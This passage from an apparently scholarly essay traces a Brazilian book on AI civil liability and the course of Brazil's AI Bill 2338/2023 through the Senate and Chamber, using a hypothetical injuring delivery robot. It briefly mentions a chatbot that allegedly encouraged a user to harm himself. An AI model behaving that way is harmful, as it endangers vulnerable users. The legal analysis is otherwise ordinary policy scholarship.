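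Magrani and his co-authors could plausibly reply that strict liability adjusts to such differences without legislation, because companies whose systems injure people more often also pay more often. But they would have to assume that every harm leads to a claim, and they would still need to show why a low-risk program should face a stricter rule than a careless human doing the same work.

Judging each case separately also creates uncertainty. Cadorim, Giolo Junior and Saraiva consider the risk-activity clause the main tool available in Brazil, but find that it lacks adequate criteria for distinguishing between AI risks. Until higher courts supply them, the delivery company and the injured man cannot know whether liability is strict or what he has to prove. Ribeiro's second criticism seems stronger than the first, but it is more an objection to a uniform rule than to strict liability for machines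 that can physically injure people.

### Directors and administrative penalties

If the delivery company has to pay the man, it may want to recover the money from the director who bought the robots. Ana Frazão's chapter deals with this kind of personal liability. In its headings, she describes directors' liability as fault-based and says that this regime still applies to decisions based on AI. The fault would be a breach of the duty of diligence, which is the duty to manage the company with proper care.

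Frazão divides such breaches into two old categories of fault. She applies *culpa in eligendo*, or fault in choosing, to the choice of technology, and *culpa in vigilando*, or fault in supervising, to a failure to monitor the technology and to its misuse. Lawyers traditionally used both for employers who had hired or supervised their workers badly. The categories matter less for employers since the Civil Code of 2002 made them strictly liable for their employees, but they suit a director who relies on a machine.

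If the director bought the cheapest robots without asking whether anyone could limit their learning, the director would be at fault for the choice. If the director had chosen well but then ignored reports of eleven near-misses in a month, the fault would lie in monitoring. In either case, a court doesn't need to understand how the robot learned to keep moving, because it can judge what the director asked, read and did.

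Holding directors liable only for a lack of diligence is compatible with holding the company strictly liable. The company profits from the robots and can insure them. A strictly liable director would in effect guarantee the company's technology with personal assets, and few sensible people would take the job on those terms. It is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough, because a delivery company will usually know far less about the robots than their manufacturer does. Frazão spends about eight pages on criteria for the duty of diligence, more than on choosing and monitoring combined.

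Miriam Wimmer's chapter is about the penalties public authorities impose on companies for breaking administrative rules. A fine punishes rather than compensates, so the requirement of culpability, meaning blame for the breach, is more serious. Wimmer's headings link this problem to opacity. If a city wanted to fine a delivery company for its robot's conduct, it might be unable to show that anyone at the company knew or should have known how the robot behaved. She considers transparency and auditing as one possible answer and strict liability as another. Strict liability would make the fine easier to impose, but punishing a company that may have done nothing wrong is harder to defend than making it compensate someone its robot injured.

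## Later use of the book and its authors' part in Brazil's AI bill

By the end of 2022, postgraduate students were citing the collection in their work on liability and the right to explanation, and four of its contributors had helped draft an AI law for the Senate. The Senate has since rewritten the draft's liability rules, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not yet voted on the revised bill.

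### Citations and later collections

The clearest evidence of the book's use comes from three dissertations and theses from 2022. Ribeiro cites Mulholland on development risk and Magrani and his co-authors on strict liability. Faria uses Xavier and Spaler's chapter on the segregated fund and Mulholland's on compulsory insurance. Frajhof draws again on the chapter on explanation that she wrote with Mulholland.

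Faria and Frajhof both wrote under Mulholland's supervision, so it is no surprise that they knew the book. Ribeiro's dissertation is better evidence of the book's standing, because Ribeiro treats Mulholland and Magrani as representative of the literature being criticised. This suggests that within three years the collection was a normal place to look for Brazilian views on AI and liability, although one dissertation can't show how widely lawyers used it.

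The evidence that courts have used the book is weaker. Two court libraries list it, so judges and their staff could easily consult it, but that doesn't mean anyone relied on it in a judgment.

Counting citations to the book would in any case understate the reach of its arguments, because several contributors published similar work elsewhere. When Mulholland argued against Tepedino and Silva in 2026, for example, she cited their journal article rather than the book.

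Many of the book's contributors also wrote for later collections. Tepedino and Silva's 2020 volume dealt only with AI in civil law. Frazão and Mulholland both wrote for a 2021 volume, *Direito digital e inteligência artificial: diálogos entre Brasil e Europa*, which included Brazilian and European writers.

The largest addition since 2019 is generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The book's contributors mostly had in mind systems that classify, predict or move, such as credit models and self-driving cars. Mulholland's 2026 article discusses a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user to harm himself. Generative AI has also made copyright one of the main disputes over the AI bill, a subject on which the collection has no chapter.

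### The commission of jurists

In September 2021, before the Senate turned to the jurists, the Chamber passed Bill 21/2020, a short text consisting mostly of principles. It made fault-based liability the default for those who develop and operate AI systems, with exceptions that included consumer cases. The man whose hip the delivery robot broke would have had to prove negligence unless consumer law covered his claim.

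In early 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for this bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar, was its rapporteur, responsible for writing the report. Frazão, Bioni, Wimmer and Medon were members, as was Juliano Maranhão, who later wrote with Almada about how Brazil's rules differ from Europe's.

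The commission delivered a report of more than 900 pages in December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as Bill 2338/2023 the following May.

Four of the commission's 18 members had written for the book, a large share for one collection, but most of them were already prominent in the field and the Senate may well have chosen them for their other work. Wimmer was a director of the ANPD, and Medon had published his own book on liability. None of the contributors who wrote the collection's main chapters on liability, including Mulholland, Tepedino and Magrani, were on the commission.

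### Liability in the 2023 bill

Article 27 of the 2023 bill required suppliers and operators of AI systems to fully repair any harm they caused, however autonomous the system was. Liability was strict for high-risk systems and for excessive-risk systems, which the bill prohibited. For all other systems, the court would presume fault, and the supplier or operator would have to prove it had not been negligent.

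The bill listed autonomous vehicles as high-risk where they could physically endanger people, and a 35 kg pavement robot would plausibly count. The injured man would then not have to prove that the manufacturer or the delivery company was negligent. If a music recommendation program caused harm, its supplier could still avoid liability by showing that it had taken proper care.

Under Article 28, a company could avoid liability by showing that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the harm was due solely to the victim, a third party or an external event. There was no defence for dangers that science could not have revealed. The manufacturer could hardly call the robot's own learning an external event, so it would probably have been liable.

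This is close to the outcome Mulholland wanted for development risk. Strict liability for dangerous systems is close to the position of Magrani and his co-authors, but they justified it by the complexity of AI, whereas the bill made it depend on risk. Much of Ribeiro's criticism that writers treat all AI alike therefore does not apply to the bill.

This scheme more likely came from the European Parliament than from the book. In October 2020 the Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and a presumption of fault for other operators. The 2023 bill has the same two levels, and no chapter of the book is known to have proposed them together.

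Article 27 made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable "to the extent of their participation" in the harm, a phrase that could have hurt victims. Suppose a court held the manufacturer 70% responsible for the broken hip and the delivery company 30%. The man could claim R$210,000 of his R$300,000 from the manufacturer and R$90,000 from the delivery company. If the delivery company were bankrupt, he might never receive its share. He could perhaps avoid this by relying on the Consumer Code, which the bill left in force. The Code generally lets a victim claim the whole sum from any of the suppliers responsible.

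### What the Senate passed

The Senate created a temporary committee in August 2023 to examine the bill and related proposals, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. According to Gomes, these included a bill on AI systems that assist doctors, lawyers and judges. His drafts drew criticism for their detail. IAB, the Brazilian lawyers' institute, issued an opinion calling his July 2024 version extremely complex. It argued that the law should regulate uses of the technology through general principles, because rules based on technical standards soon become obsolete.

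The bill received almost 200 amendments before the party blocs reached an agreement (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The text still classifies systems by risk, based on their impact on people's lives and fundamental rights, but its liability chapter is very different from the one in the 2023 version.

The Senate dropped the automatic link between high risk and strict liability. Under its text, the Consumer Code still governs consumer cases, and the Civil Code and special statutes govern the rest. To decide which regime applies, a judge must consider how autonomous and risky the system is, who the parties are, and whether the law already has a regime for them. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the claim, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

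This is much closer to the view of Tepedino and Silva, who wanted courts to apply existing law and examine each activity in context. The injured man would again have to argue that running learning robots on a pavement is a risky activity under article 927 of the Civil Code. His argument would be stronger than in 2019, because the judge would have to consider the robot's autonomy and risk under the statute. That partly answers the complaint by Cadorim and her co-authors that the risk-activity clause lacks criteria for AI, although the Senate's text does not specify how much weight each factor should have.

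The rule on the burden of proof may matter more in practice, because it helps victims of opaque systems without subjecting all those systems to strict liability. This seems better than a uniform strict rule for a chess program or a music recommender, but the 2023 text was clearer for machines that can injure people. Under that text, victims would have known from the start what they had to prove.

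Leaving liability to existing codes is an obvious compromise for parties that can't agree on a new rule, and many Brazilian civil lawyers held views similar to Tepedino and Silva's, so the two did not necessarily persuade the Senate.

### Explanation, inferences and precaution

The 2023 bill parallels the collection's chapters on data protection more closely than its chapters on liability. The bill would have given people affected by an AI system a right to an explanation of its decision, including the system's logic and the main criteria. Companies would have had 15 days to reply, with one extension allowed. People could also have requested human review of decisions that significantly affected their interests, unless the company proved that review was impossible. For those decisions, the bill would have restored the human reviewer that Bolsonaro's veto had removed from the LGPD.

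It went further on inferences, allowing a person to contest a decision based on unreasonable ones. These included inferences that were drawn from unsuitable data, used statistically unreliable methods, or did not take proper account of the individual. The last ground would apply to the case of the shop assistant with the perfect repayment record.

Veronese and his co-authors had discussed very similar criteria in the collection, but they took them from Wachter and Mittelstadt, and the commission could have done the same.

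Bioni and Luciano's chapter on precaution seems the most likely direct connection between the book and the bill. The 2023 bill required impact assessments for high-risk systems. Where the effects might be irreversible, it expressly invoked the precautionary principle and required assessors to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. Bioni sat on the commission, so his work on precaution may well have contributed to this provision. But the principle was well known in Brazilian environmental law, and other members could have proposed it.

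The Senate's text keeps the rights to explanation, challenge and human review but gives them only to people affected by high-risk systems. The shop assistant could use them only if the bank's lending model were classed as high-risk. Otherwise she would still depend on article 20 of the LGPD, which gives her a weaker right to a review.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, then created a special committee. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) gave it 33 full members, plus one seat that rotates among smaller parties. Congresso em Foco reported that Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur, and that Luísa Canziani would chair the committee.

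The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to a report by Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a school and research association that Bioni co-founded. The organisation also sent the deputies a submission that September, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. The Senate's text makes the ANPD, where Wimmer is a director, the coordinator of AI regulation. If the Chamber keeps that arrangement while she is still a director, she will help enforce a law she helped draft.

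Motta wanted the committee to vote by 9 June 2026 and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Aguinaldo Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Consulting the Senate made sense because any amendments by the Chamber have to go back there. By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

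Senado Notícias reported on 1 October, in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), that 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill in the Chamber. Payment of authors and publishers is also contested. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, noted in November that the bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders.

On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, which is due to begin on 23 December. Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) listed the budget and the regulation of large technology companies among the matters expected to benefit, though the latter may not refer to the AI bill. The Chamber also fast-tracked 16 bills that day. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, mentions one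 on taxing data-centre services and another on giving police access to platform users' data without a prior court order. By 5 December there was no sign of a vote on the AI bill.

Newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber's rules normally shelve unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but they exempt bills from the Senate, so Bill 2338/2023 would not be shelved. The special committee would end, and the new Chamber would have to decide who takes over Aguinaldo Ribeiro's work.
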